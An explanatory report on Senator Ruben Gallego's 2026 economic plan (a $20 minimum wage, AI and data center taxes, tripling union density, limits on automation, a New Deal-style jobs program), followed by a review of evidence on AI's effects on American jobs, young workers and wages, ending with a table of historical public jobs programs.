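# Senator Gallego's 2026 Plan on AI Job Loss, Wages and Unions

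## What did Senator Gallego propose?

*Saving the Middle Class and Restoring the American Dream* is a 32-page economic plan that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, released on 7 October 2026. It covers what the federal government should do about stagnant pay and about the jobs that automation and artificial intelligence (AI) may eliminate. The main measures are a $20 federal minimum wage, new taxes on data centers and AI, a tripling of union density (the share of employees who are union members) by 2035, and a public jobs program in the style of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to mass unemployment in the 1930s. In a public jobs program, government pays people to do publicly useful work, either directly or through local bodies and nonprofits. Gallego intends his for displaced workers, meaning people who lose a job through no fault of their own because an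 employer automates, moves or ends the work.

Senator Ruben Gallego won his seat in 2024, in a state that Donald Trump carried, by running ahead of Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, among key groups of voters, as Mesa reported in *Ruben Gallego's 'Big Ass Truck' Pitch to Fellow Democrats* (2025). His case for unions draws partly on his family's experience. In a June 2026 speech, he recalled that the aunts, uncles and cousins who held union construction jobs were the ones doing well, with guaranteed hours and pay. He may run for president in 2028 and has acknowledged that the plan includes policies he would champion if he did, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Political Wire's *Ruben Gallego Debuts a New Economic Plan* (2026).

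### From the June memo to the October plan

The plan followed several narrower proposals. Gallego published an energy plan in 2025 and a housing plan in January 2026, both aimed at lowering prices. In February he introduced a bill for a $20 minimum wage. In early June he released a short memo that grouped his ideas on jobs and pay under five "pillars", and presented it in his speech to the Communications Workers of America, a labor union.

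Senator Ruben Gallego's press release called the memo's framework "just a starting point", and the memo invited people at any stage of working life to send in stories and suggestions through an online form by 7 August. Gallego released the full plan in October, two months after that deadline. He discussed it with reporters in the Phoenix area the following weekend, as his office noted in *In Arizona, Gallego Touts Plan to Strengthen Middle Class* (2026). He does not appear to have added to it in November, so the October version is the current one.

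### Why lower prices are not enough, in Gallego's account

Affordability was a major topic in American politics in 2026, and most of the discussion was about prices. Senator Ruben Gallego accepts that people face a cost-of-living crisis, but he argues that cheaper housing and energy do little for someone whose pay has stopped rising or who has lost their job. He writes in the memo that an agenda that "ignores wage stagnation and unemployment" misses a root cause of the problem. He calls pay and jobs "the other side of affordability".

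Americans could once raise a family on a blue-collar wage. In the 1990s and 2000s, Gallego argues, elites and corporations made policies encouraging companies to move blue-collar jobs abroad, and told everyone else to get ahead by earning a college degree and moving to a big, fast-growing city. Now automation and offshoring threaten office and service work too, so that path looks as unreliable as blue-collar work. Gallego therefore treats AI as the latest stage of a problem that began with factory closures, which is why his plan combines measures on AI with measures on trade, mergers and rural transport.

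Gallego blames policy more than technology. He says the federal government "has created an unbalanced economic system", partly through a tax code that rewards employers for replacing people. The memo proposes changing the code to favor work over automation, but doesn't explain how the code currently favors automation. The usual argument is that companies can deduct both wages and equipment from their taxable profit, but owe payroll tax only on wages. The employer's share for Social Security and Medicare is 7.65%, or $3,825 a year on a $50,000 salary, so a machine or software subscription that costs the same as a worker before tax costs less after it.

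What policy can achieve depends on what caused the imbalance. If policy created it, policy can correct it, but if the main cause is that machines are getting better and cheaper, changes to taxes and labor law might slow the replacement of workers or share out the gains without bringing the old jobs back. Gallego does not fully commit to policy as the cause. He grants in the memo that the effects of new technology "are not yet certain", and he bases the case there for a stronger safety net partly on workers' justified anxiety about the future.

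Senator Ruben Gallego does give figures for his claim about pay. In a release on union rights, *Support includes backing bipartisan legislation to protect workers’ right to organize*, his office states that annual wages for the bottom 90% of households grew 44% between 1979 and 2023, while average incomes for the richest 1% grew more than 180%. The two numbers may not be strictly comparable, because one measures wages and the other incomes. Growth of 44% over 44 years is a little over 0.8% a year, which is slow but not quite stagnation.

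Business groups in Arizona dispute Gallego's diagnosis as well as his remedies. Danny Seiden, who heads the Arizona Chamber of Commerce & Industry, told Christopher Boan for *Gallego's $20 Federal Minimum Wage Plan Draws Criticism* (2026) that the market has labor shortages, with pay far above the minimum wage and signing bonuses for people willing to train. That is a fair point about trades in which employers compete for recruits, but it is little evidence about fast-food workers or recent graduates looking for office work, whom Gallego also has in mind.

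### The five pillars

Gallego named the pillars in June, and his office still described the October plan as having five. The fullest published account of the October measures is Tosin Akintola's article in Reason, a libertarian magazine. It is hostile to the plan but often quotes it directly. The table lists each main measure under the June pillar it fits best, with figures reported by Gallego's office, Akintola and Boan.

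| Pillar | Measure | Number or date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise wages and improve benefits | Higher federal minimum wage | $20 an hour by 2030 | Bill, introduced February 2026 |
| | Stronger unions | Triple union density by 2035 | Goal, backed by specific changes to labor law |
| | Higher overtime and holiday pay; sick, vacation and family leave | — | Proposal in outline |
| 2. Create and protect quality blue-collar jobs | Taxes on data centers, AI and automation | 10% of data centers' gross receipts | Detailed for data centers, outline for the rest |
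| | Limits on automation | — | Options, not yet rules |
| | Stricter merger law | Ban on mergers involving companies worth over $100 billion | Detailed proposal |
| 3. Restore worker trust in government | Public jobs program | — | Proposal in outline |
| | Expanded unemployment insurance; limits on workplace surveillance | — | Proposal in outline |
| 4. Expand job-creating entrepreneurship outside "superstar cities" | Help for smaller cities, rural areas and tribal communities | — | Goal |
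| 5. Help workers find jobs faster | Rules on fake job advertisements; more apprenticeships | — | Goal |

Gross receipts are all the money a business takes in, before it subtracts costs. The data center tax is an excise tax, a tax on a particular good, service or activity. Unemployment insurance provides temporary payments to people who have lost a job, and the states run it under federal rules.

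The minimum wage increase is the measure closest to becoming law, though only in the sense that Senator Ruben Gallego has introduced a bill for it. The bill would raise the minimum wage to $20 over three years, then increase it each year in line with inflation or growth in gross domestic product (GDP), whichever is higher. Gallego had earlier backed bills for $15 and $17.

Gallego also supports two related bills that, as far as anyone has shown, are not part of the plan. One is the PRO Act, a long-standing Democratic bill to strengthen the right to organize. The other is the Restoring Overtime Pay Act, which he introduced with several colleagues and which his office expects to expand or strengthen overtime protection for nearly 30 million workers. That bill mainly concerns who qualifies for time-and-a-half after 40 hours a week, whereas the October plan, as Akintola describes it, calls for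 higher rates of overtime pay.

### What changed between June and October

The union goal grew the most. In the June memo, Gallego wanted to "double private sector union density by 2035". In the October text, as Akintola quotes it, the goal was to "triple union density by 2035".

The October goal moves from doubling union density to tripling it, and the base seems to have changed as well. The June goal covered only employees of private companies. The quoted October goal has no such limit, and one of the means to reach it is "granting all workers collective bargaining rights", which also suggests that the target covers the whole workforce, including government employees. Public employees belong to unions at several times the rate of private ones, so density is higher across all workers than in private companies alone, and tripling it is a far more ambitious target than doubling private-sector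 density. Including the public sector does not make the target much easier to reach, because government employs too few people to supply the growth. Most of the new members would still have to come from private firms.

Boan also describes the goal loosely, as tripling union membership, meaning the number of members. If the workforce grows by 2035, tripling the share of employees in unions would take more than three times as many members. Akintola's version is safer to rely on because it is a direct quotation.

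Gallego also became more specific about how to reach the goal. In June he promised "stronger unions" and said he would explore sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers set pay and conditions for a whole industry rather than a single employer or workplace. He told a reporter that he would probably start with fast-food workers, delivery drivers and others in low-wage work, and that the approach was "not going to make sense for every sector", according to NOTUS's *Ruben Gallego, Flirting With 2028 Bid, Backs Key Demands of Labor Unions*. The October measures that Akintola lists would change how unions form. The government would automatically certify a union once more than half the workers had signed cards authorizing it, and employers could no longer hold captive audience meetings, which are compulsory meetings where management argues against the union. Neither Akintola nor Boan mentions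 sectoral bargaining. It was no longer a headline idea by October, though it may still appear somewhere in the 32 pages.

AI, by contrast, went from a minor part of the plan to a more central one. The term appears once in the June memo, in a passage on protecting blue-collar workers that lists "AI-driven displacement" alongside full automation and offshoring. Gallego said more about AI in the accompanying speech, where he called for blue-collar jobs that could survive the AI boom and for workers to share in its riches. In October, Everett's Semafor report, *Gallego rolls out ambitious plan to insulate workers against AI* (2026), presented the whole plan as a response to AI. Boan instead led with the minimum wage, and the headline of Akintola's article is about higher taxes and more unions.

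The jobs program reflects this shift. In June Gallego suggested that people in public jobs could support service nonprofits, care for children, build infrastructure or do other community work, and he did not restrict who could hold the jobs. The October version, in the words Akintola quotes, "funds jobs that allow AI-displaced workers to help families and serve communities". This sounds more like care and community service than construction, and it names a particular group of people. It is less clear whether the program would exclude everyone else. A strict limit would be awkward to apply because somebody would have to decide whether AI was the reason each person lost their job, and employers often have several reasons at once. Either way, Gallego has not described a job guarantee, which would offer a public job to everyone who wants one.

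In June, Gallego proposed making the tax code less favorable to automation, offshoring and financial engineering, but didn't specify whom he would tax. In October, he proposed taxing data centers and AI companies, companies that automate (through what the plan calls a corporate "robot" tax) and people with capital gains. Boan writes that the data center taxes would pay for the higher minimum wage, but this must be a mistake, at least for private employers, who would pay the higher wages themselves. Akintola links the new revenue to the plan's social programs, which makes more sense.

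The most contentious additions are the limits on automation. In the memo, Gallego wanted to encourage technology that makes workers more productive and creates new kinds of jobs, while protecting workers in services, transportation and manufacturing from full automation. The October plan goes further on protection. According to Akintola, Gallego would consider banning "complete automation", imposing "hard caps on technology deployment" and requiring "human operators". He would also make employers bargain with workers over new workplace technology.

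Akintola objects that such limits might save jobs for a while but could cripple companies whose whole business is autonomy, such as driverless taxi and delivery firms, and could hurt automated manufacturing in aerospace, health care and defense. This seems right about an outright ban, since a driverless taxi company that must employ drivers has no reason to exist. The objection is much weaker against compulsory bargaining, because a union could agree to the new technology in exchange for retraining, severance pay or a share of the savings. The plan groups these measures together as protections for workers, but they would affect a company that wanted to automate in very different ways, so the plan's impact depends heavily on which of them Gallego would put into a bill.

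### The smaller measures

Both versions of the plan include antitrust measures, which Gallego intends to help workers as much as shoppers. When only a few employers in an area hire for a given kind of work, low-paid workers have nowhere better to go, so pay stays low. In June he called for stronger antitrust laws and wanted antitrust agencies to promote competition for labor. In October he proposed to ban mergers involving companies worth more than $100 billion, discourage other large mergers through the tax code, and increase scrutiny of "serial small merger rollups", in which one buyer acquires many small firms through deals that can each be too small to attract regulators' attention. Akintola expects all this to backfire, with employers cutting jobs to pay their taxes. That objection applies to the taxes but not to blocking mergers, which leaves both companies with the staff they had and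 avoids the layoffs that often follow a merger.

Gallego also wants the government to invest in selected industries as part of his proposals on blue-collar jobs. He lists domestic chipmaking, international tourism, hospitality and entertainment. Of these, only chipmaking is a familiar choice on national security grounds. He wants to replace President Trump's trade policy with one aimed at countries he accuses of cheating, above all China.

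The memo's only mention of workplace surveillance is a promise to regulate "technology-induced worker surveillance". The term would cover software that logs keystrokes, tracks a driver's location or times a warehouse worker's every task. Gallego has not proposed a rule on what employers may collect. The October requirement to bargain over workplace technology might offer some protection, but only to workers who have someone to bargain for them. To enforce labor law in general, the plan includes an "Office of Worker Advocacy", a "Worker Empowerment Corps" and joint action by several federal agencies.

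The fifth pillar responds to complaints about looking for work, which Gallego says has become a nightmare, especially for young people. He would regulate "ghost jobs", which are advertisements for positions the employer doesn't intend to fill. Violations would be hard to prove, since an employer can always say it found no suitable candidate. He would also expand registered apprenticeships, which are paid jobs with training to a government-approved standard, and the pre-apprenticeship courses that prepare people for them. By October he had linked this to the union goal by promising more career pathways into union work.

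The fourth pillar covers regional economic development. Gallego argues that large "superstar" cities have grown strongly for twenty years while smaller cities, rural areas and tribal communities have often fallen behind. He would lend federal staff and expertise to local governments for economic development, promote competition in rural food systems, cut red tape for small businesses and small manufacturers, and invest in transport links between small and midsize cities and the national economy. He says he wants people to be able to find a good job, raise a family and retire where they want to live. This pillar has the least to do with AI of the five, and neither Akintola nor Boan discusses it.

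## What has AI done to American jobs and wages so far?

Gallego's case for the plan starts from the claims that AI is displacing workers and that wages have stagnated. The evidence supports a narrow form of the first claim. Employers in some office occupations are hiring fewer young people, and AI is probably part of the reason, but economists have not found widespread job loss. Typical pay has grown slowly since the late 1970s, but most of that slow growth came long before companies had today's AI, so the two problems are more separate than the plan makes them look.

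### The official figures

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, with 6.9 million people unemployed, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). That is low by historical standards. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The margin of error on the monthly change is more than 100,000, so a loss of 6,000 is too small to distinguish from no change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. Over the previous year, employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month.

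The unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point even though hiring had stalled, because the labor force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by about 178,000. It has shrunk by 1 million in a year. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at the research firm High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job already have one, leaving employers few people to hire. He may be right, but the rate also leaves out people who have given up looking, such as a graduate who stops after eight months of applications. If AI were mainly keeping people out of their first jobs, the unemployment rate would therefore miss some of the harm.

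AI doesn't seem to have caused much of November's job losses. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and transportation and warehousing lost 13,000. Much of that work is physical, and current AI does it badly or not at all. But this is weak evidence in either direction, because the labor force has roughly 170 million people, and AI could eliminate tens of thousands of jobs in a few occupations without moving the national unemployment rate by a tenth of a point.

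### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They include a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason.

Counts of layoff announcements can miss many lost jobs, because companies don't usually announce that they have frozen hiring, dropped a job they planned to advertise, or let a team shrink as people leave. The counts can also be too high, since executives have a motive to cite AI, which sounds better to investors than weak sales or having hired too many people. Some companies may also be cutting staff to pay for AI, rather than because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements,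 said in April that whether or not AI is replacing particular jobs, the money for those jobs is going to AI.

Challenger's monthly figures are a reason to be wary of counting AI job losses by the reasons employers give. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. In October they cited it for 1,265, the fewest of the year. AI's ability to replace workers did not fall that much in five months, so the swing must come largely from a few big announcements and from how companies choose to explain their cuts. Over 2026 as a whole, companies have cited market and economic conditions more often than AI.

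Goldman has also tried to model the effect instead of counting announcements. As of June, it estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. That would be 132,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of the labor force. The monthly loss is still noticeable next to average job growth of 67,000 a month.

Dong and Briggs see job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs. They also find that parts of the economy with higher AI adoption have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth. The relationship is statistically significant but doesn't establish that AI is the cause. For example, more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with 25% of all business establishments, but tech companies also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic, so they would have had more jobs to cut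 even without AI.

In August, Goldman researchers called AI's effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, a Goldman memo also described effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

The people who do lose their jobs seem to suffer badly. Goldman's researchers found that the search for new work takes about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and older are hurt the most, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). Gallego has these displaced workers in mind, though there aren't many of them yet.

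### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

A much larger number, 1.5 million, comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The US has that many fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would suggest (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million.

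Most of the missing jobs were never created. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that employers would have had to create to reach the path. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off", because nobody hired them.

The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline years. The years from 2005 to 2019 include a deep recession and a decade-long recovery, and a different starting year would give a different number. There is also no good reason to expect white-collar work to grow at its old pace when the labor force is shrinking. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Their method measures the shortfall from all causes, which may include AI.

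Their figures on job advertisements are more direct evidence of AI's effect, because they compare industries. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries with widespread AI use was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. The drop is modest, but it is where one would expect AI to affect jobs first.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

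The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, on millions of American workers through June 2026. They sorted occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how far AI could do or assist an occupation's tasks. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, with workers of the same age in less exposed ones.

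Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. In the previous version of their paper (2025), which used data through September 2025, the gap was 16%. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no evidence of displacement across the whole economy.

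A 19% gap in young people's employment between more and less exposed occupations can come partly from growth in the less exposed ones, for instance because hospitals are hiring. If employment started at 100 in both groups and grew to 110 in the less exposed group, a 19% gap would put employment in the exposed group at about 89, a fall of 11% rather than 19%.

AI explains several details better than a general slump does. The declines are mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of a person. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The 2025 version also controls for shocks to individual firms. A company that cut back on everyone would not produce the result, because employment would fall for both its exposed and unexposed young workers. The gap remains after excluding technology firms and computer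 occupations, and after accounting for remote work.

AI would also plausibly affect beginners first. Much entry-level office work consists of routine tasks that someone can describe in writing, such as drafting a standard document or fixing a simple bug, and these are the tasks AI has been able to do longest. An experienced employee's knowledge of particular clients and systems is harder to replace. Managers can also leave a vacancy unfilled much more easily than they can fire someone who is doing good work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do find that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than from people leaving or losing jobs.

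*Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in France. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. But terminations have fallen too, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment. So an exposed occupation can become much harder to enter while the number of people in it barely changes.

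If Gallego's jobs program were open only to people who had lost a job to AI, it would miss those who never got a first job, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest.

### Studies that find little or nothing

Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for the same problem in unemployment data and didn't find it. Their paper, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), uses the government's monthly household survey for June through August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They thought 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI to make the effect detectable.

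Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added the "sidelined unemployed", people who say they want a job but are not counted in the official rate. This raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no statistically significant increase in 2026. The result partly addresses the concern that the official rate misses harm to graduates who have given up looking for work.

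Fairlie and Wu's result and the payroll result can both be true. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed in the household survey but does not appear among software developers in the payroll data. Fairlie and Wu also studied graduates in general, and an average can hide a bad market for some majors. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes research finding that the job market for computer science and related majors has been about as tough as the one graduates face in a major recession. The household survey also covers far fewer people than ADP's records, so it could miss a moderate effect on a small group.

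Danish data provide stronger evidence against the AI explanation. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI could plausibly affect, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Most American studies have to infer AI use from occupation, but Humlum and Vestergaard knew who used chatbots and which employers encouraged it, so they could compare adopters with non-adopters. They found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and their estimates rule out average changes of more than a couple of percent. They also found a decline in early-career employment like the American one, but it was no worse at firms that had adopted AI.

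That last finding counts against the view that AI caused the decline, because if AI were doing the work of junior staff, the firms using it should be the ones hiring fewer of them. Some employers, though, may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to change the work, whether or not they had adopted it yet. A bigger limitation is that Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop in 2024, when using AI at work mostly meant asking a chatbot for help. Their study is good evidence that chatbots had little effect on Danish workers by then, but much weaker evidence about how AI agents are affecting American hiring in late 2026. *The Class of 2026 Is Struggling to Find Jobs*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, uses 2025 research that matches the Danish study to support the view that AI is not behind current graduates' trouble, but that research is too old to support that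 conclusion.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce is changing. It calculates what share of workers would have to switch occupation to restore the mix of an earlier month, and compares the years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the periods when computers and the internet spread through offices. In the lab's first report, in October 2025, Martha Gimbel and her colleagues found no discernible disruption. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the early internet years, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. This is a sensible test of the claim that AI is transforming work as a whole, but it can't show much about 22-year-olds in a few occupations, because they are too few to shift the national mix.

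### Interest rates or AI?

The rise in interest rates is the most serious rival explanation for young workers' trouble in the job market. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Expensive borrowing makes companies postpone expansion. People looking for a first job depend on new vacancies, so they suffer first.

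Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that the timing fits interest rates and does not fit AI. They point out that in the payroll data, almost half of the decline for young workers in exposed occupations had already happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out. Few companies could have reorganized their work around it so quickly. They also argue that the downturn in exposed occupations began months before ChatGPT's release, as Axios reports in *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Google sells AI and has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about timing is still a good one.

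Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They accept that interest rates affect employment overall but argue that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately in the exposed occupations. In the August revision, they controlled for how sensitive different jobs are to rate increases, and the gap remained.

Later data have strengthened their argument. The gap kept widening through June 2026, three years after that round of rate increases ended, when the effects of a shock from 2022 and 2023 should have been fading. But they now acknowledge that some of the divergence began before generative AI. They also report that the gap shrinks when they control for education, which suggests that part of it reflects a poor job market for graduates of all kinds. The pattern is stronger in their ADP sample than in national surveys,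 so the sample may exaggerate the national trend. They call their findings early, descriptive indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis is mixed on AI's effect on jobs. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which firms neither expand nor lay people off, and newcomers have trouble getting hired. But *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in the bank's region, around Arkansas and Missouri, to changes in labor demand linked to AI. Young people's overall employment rate in that region still rose, because of changes in how many of them were in the labor force.

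Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably caused much of the early decline, and AI probably accounts for a growing part of what has happened since. Nobody has a reliable estimate of AI's share.

### Have wages stagnated?

People who say wages have stagnated usually point to the gap between growth in productivity (output per hour of work) and growth in a typical worker's pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by unions, calculates that productivity grew by 61.8% between 1979 and 2020, while typical hourly pay grew by 17.5% after inflation, or about 0.4% a year. "Typical" here refers to production and nonsupervisory employees, who make up around four-fifths of the private workforce. Gallego's figure of 44% for the bottom 90% is much higher, partly because it measures annual wages, which also rise when people work more hours.

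Economists disagree about how much of the gap between productivity and pay is real, and much of the answer depends on the choice of price index. The usual comparison adjusts pay for the prices of what workers buy and productivity for the prices of what businesses sell, and consumer prices have risen faster. If a company's output per hour rises by 2% and its prices rise by 1%, its revenue per hour rises by about 3%. If it then gives everyone a 3% raise but consumer prices have risen by 2%, its workers are only about 1% better off. Their pay has fallen behind productivity even though they still get the same share of the company's revenue.

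The size of the gap between pay and productivity also depends on which workers are measured. Average pay has kept up with productivity much better than typical pay because the highest-paid employees, such as surgeons and executives, have had large raises. So a good part of the gap is between high-paid and ordinary employees, and only part of it is between employees and owners. Stronger unions and a higher minimum wage could plausibly narrow the differences among employees, but neither would affect the part of the gap that comes from price indexes.

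Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found in *Productivity and Pay* (2017) that typical pay still grows faster when productivity does. Between 1973 and 2016, each extra percentage point of productivity growth went along with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median and average pay. If that still holds, something other than productivity has been holding typical pay down, and policies that slow productivity growth could make pay worse. This is a problem for Gallego's proposed caps on automation, but less so for the rest of his plan.

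"Stagnation" describes wages over the past year better than over the whole period since 1979. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3% over the 12 months to November 2026. Prices rose by 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year earlier.

There is little sign that AI has lowered wages. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that employers in occupations exposed to AI are changing how many people they employ rather than base pay. The loss falls on young programmers who don't get jobs, while those who do earn about what one would expect.

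### The falling labor share

The labor share is the part of gross domestic income, all income earned from production in the US, that goes to employees as pay and benefits. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a December 2026 International Business Times article, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* This puts 2026 on track to be the first year with a labor share below 50% since records began in 1929.

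The fall in workers' share of gross domestic income is better support for Gallego's view that workers are missing out on the AI boom than any of the layoff counts, but it needs careful interpretation. The share had been drifting down since around 2000, so AI can't have started the decline. Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, the value that buildings and machines lose each year. Companies are spending enormous sums on AI chips that lose their value within a few years, which raises capital's share of income even if nobody takes home a larger profit. A falling share for workers also doesn't necessarily mean falling pay. If total income grows by 5% and pay by 4%, workers get more money but a smaller share. In the past year, though, hourly pay has also failed to keep up with prices.

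### Forecasts

Most of the alarming numbers in this debate are forecasts. In June 2026 Goldman raised its estimate of the jobs AI could displace to over 9% of American jobs, or about 15 million, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). That is more than 70 times the number of layoffs Goldman has counted so far.

Briggs's explanation for the difference, as Lichtenberg reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), is that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, so most of the cuts will probably come in the next recession. This assumes that employers will treat AI as they treated earlier technologies. If he is right, the calm of 2026 is not very reassuring, and workers displaced by AI would need public jobs at the same time as everyone else who lost work in the recession.

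The consulting firm McKinsey expects a more gradual change. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that roughly 11 million workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labor. The firm thinks the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but moving workers into those jobs would be difficult. Only about one in seven of these workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and around 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

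The jobs McKinsey classes as declining are mostly in office support, retail and transportation, and more than 70% of them are in the lowest-paid 40% of the labor market. The people in these jobs differ from the young software developers in the payroll data and are more like the workers Gallego talks about.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published three scenarios for AI's effect on the economy, though they are not quite predictions. In the mildest, AI adds about as much to growth as the internet did. In the most extreme, AI outperforms people at most knowledge work, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45% (*Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, In These Times). The 60% figure is higher than the official 49.6% because Anthropic divides all income between labor and capital, which probably leaves out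 items such as taxes on production.

Conor Lynch, who wrote the left-wing magazine's article, notes that investors need something close to the extreme scenario to earn a normal return on what they have spent. Lynch thinks the investment bubble is more likely to burst and cause a recession. A recession could also bring on the layoffs, if Briggs is right about when companies automate.

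## Would a public jobs program help workers displaced by automation?

A public job would give a displaced worker an income and, judging by earlier programs, a better life than long-term unemployment. There is much less evidence that it would lead to an ordinary job afterwards. Earlier programs mostly served people who were poorer and less educated than the office workers now losing jobs to AI, so their results may not carry over. Gallego has settled little of the design, so his program could turn out well or badly.

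### What Gallego has left open

Senator Ruben Gallego has been clearer about the model for his jobs proposal, the New Deal, than about its details. His June memo proposed "New Deal-style jobs programs", while the accompanying press release, *Gallego Announces Plan to Rebuild the Middle Class, Seeks Feedback on Framework*, proposed a "New Deal-style federal jobs program". By October his office was calling it a "public service jobs program". The wording suggests a single federal program, but it is weak evidence.

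If Gallego does intend to limit the jobs to the "AI-displaced workers" of the October text quoted in Reason, one precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that supported people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Until the program's authority to accept new groups lapsed in 2022, the Labor Department had to investigate each group of layoffs and certify that trade had contributed to it. Customs records document imports, but there is no comparable record when a company stops hiring because software now drafts its documents.

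A public jobs program would be simpler if it admitted anyone who had been out of work for, say, six months, whatever the cause. It could also select places instead of people, as in the job guarantee for distressed communities in the Center for American Progress' *Blueprint for the 21st Century* (2018). That would suit a town that has lost its call center, but it would exclude a laid-off designer in a prosperous city.

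A program for displaced workers would miss first-time jobseekers, so they need a separate eligibility rule. *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026) cites Census Bureau economists who found that graduates in the majors most exposed to AI became less likely to find a first job after ChatGPT's release.

Gallego has mostly described the kinds of work the program would include, from child care to public works, and has not said who would choose the projects. Neither his office's statements nor Reason's account specifies a wage, a time limit or an administrator. The wage would presumably be at least $20 an hour if his minimum wage bill passed. In a "federal" program, a federal agency could hire people directly, or Congress could fund cities and nonprofits to do the hiring.

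The progressive Working Families Party has its own jobs program, but its platform doesn't specify how the program would work either, according to Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026). Representative Ayanna Pressley's job guarantee resolution is a little more definite, with pay of at least $25 an hour and local administration, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

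Governments that have run public jobs programs had to decide all of these points, and they decided them very differently.

| Program | Who could join | Pay | Time limit | Who ran it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works Progress Administration, US, 1935–43 | Unemployed people in need, normally one per household | $19 to $94 a month at the start | None until 1939, then a compulsory break after 18 months | Federal agency, with local sponsors | 3.3 million at its peak in 1938 |
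| Civilian Conservation Corps, US, 1933–42 | Mainly unmarried young men from poor families | $30 a month, plus food and lodging | Six months, renewable up to two years | Army (camps), other federal departments (work) | About 500,000 at its peak in 1935 |
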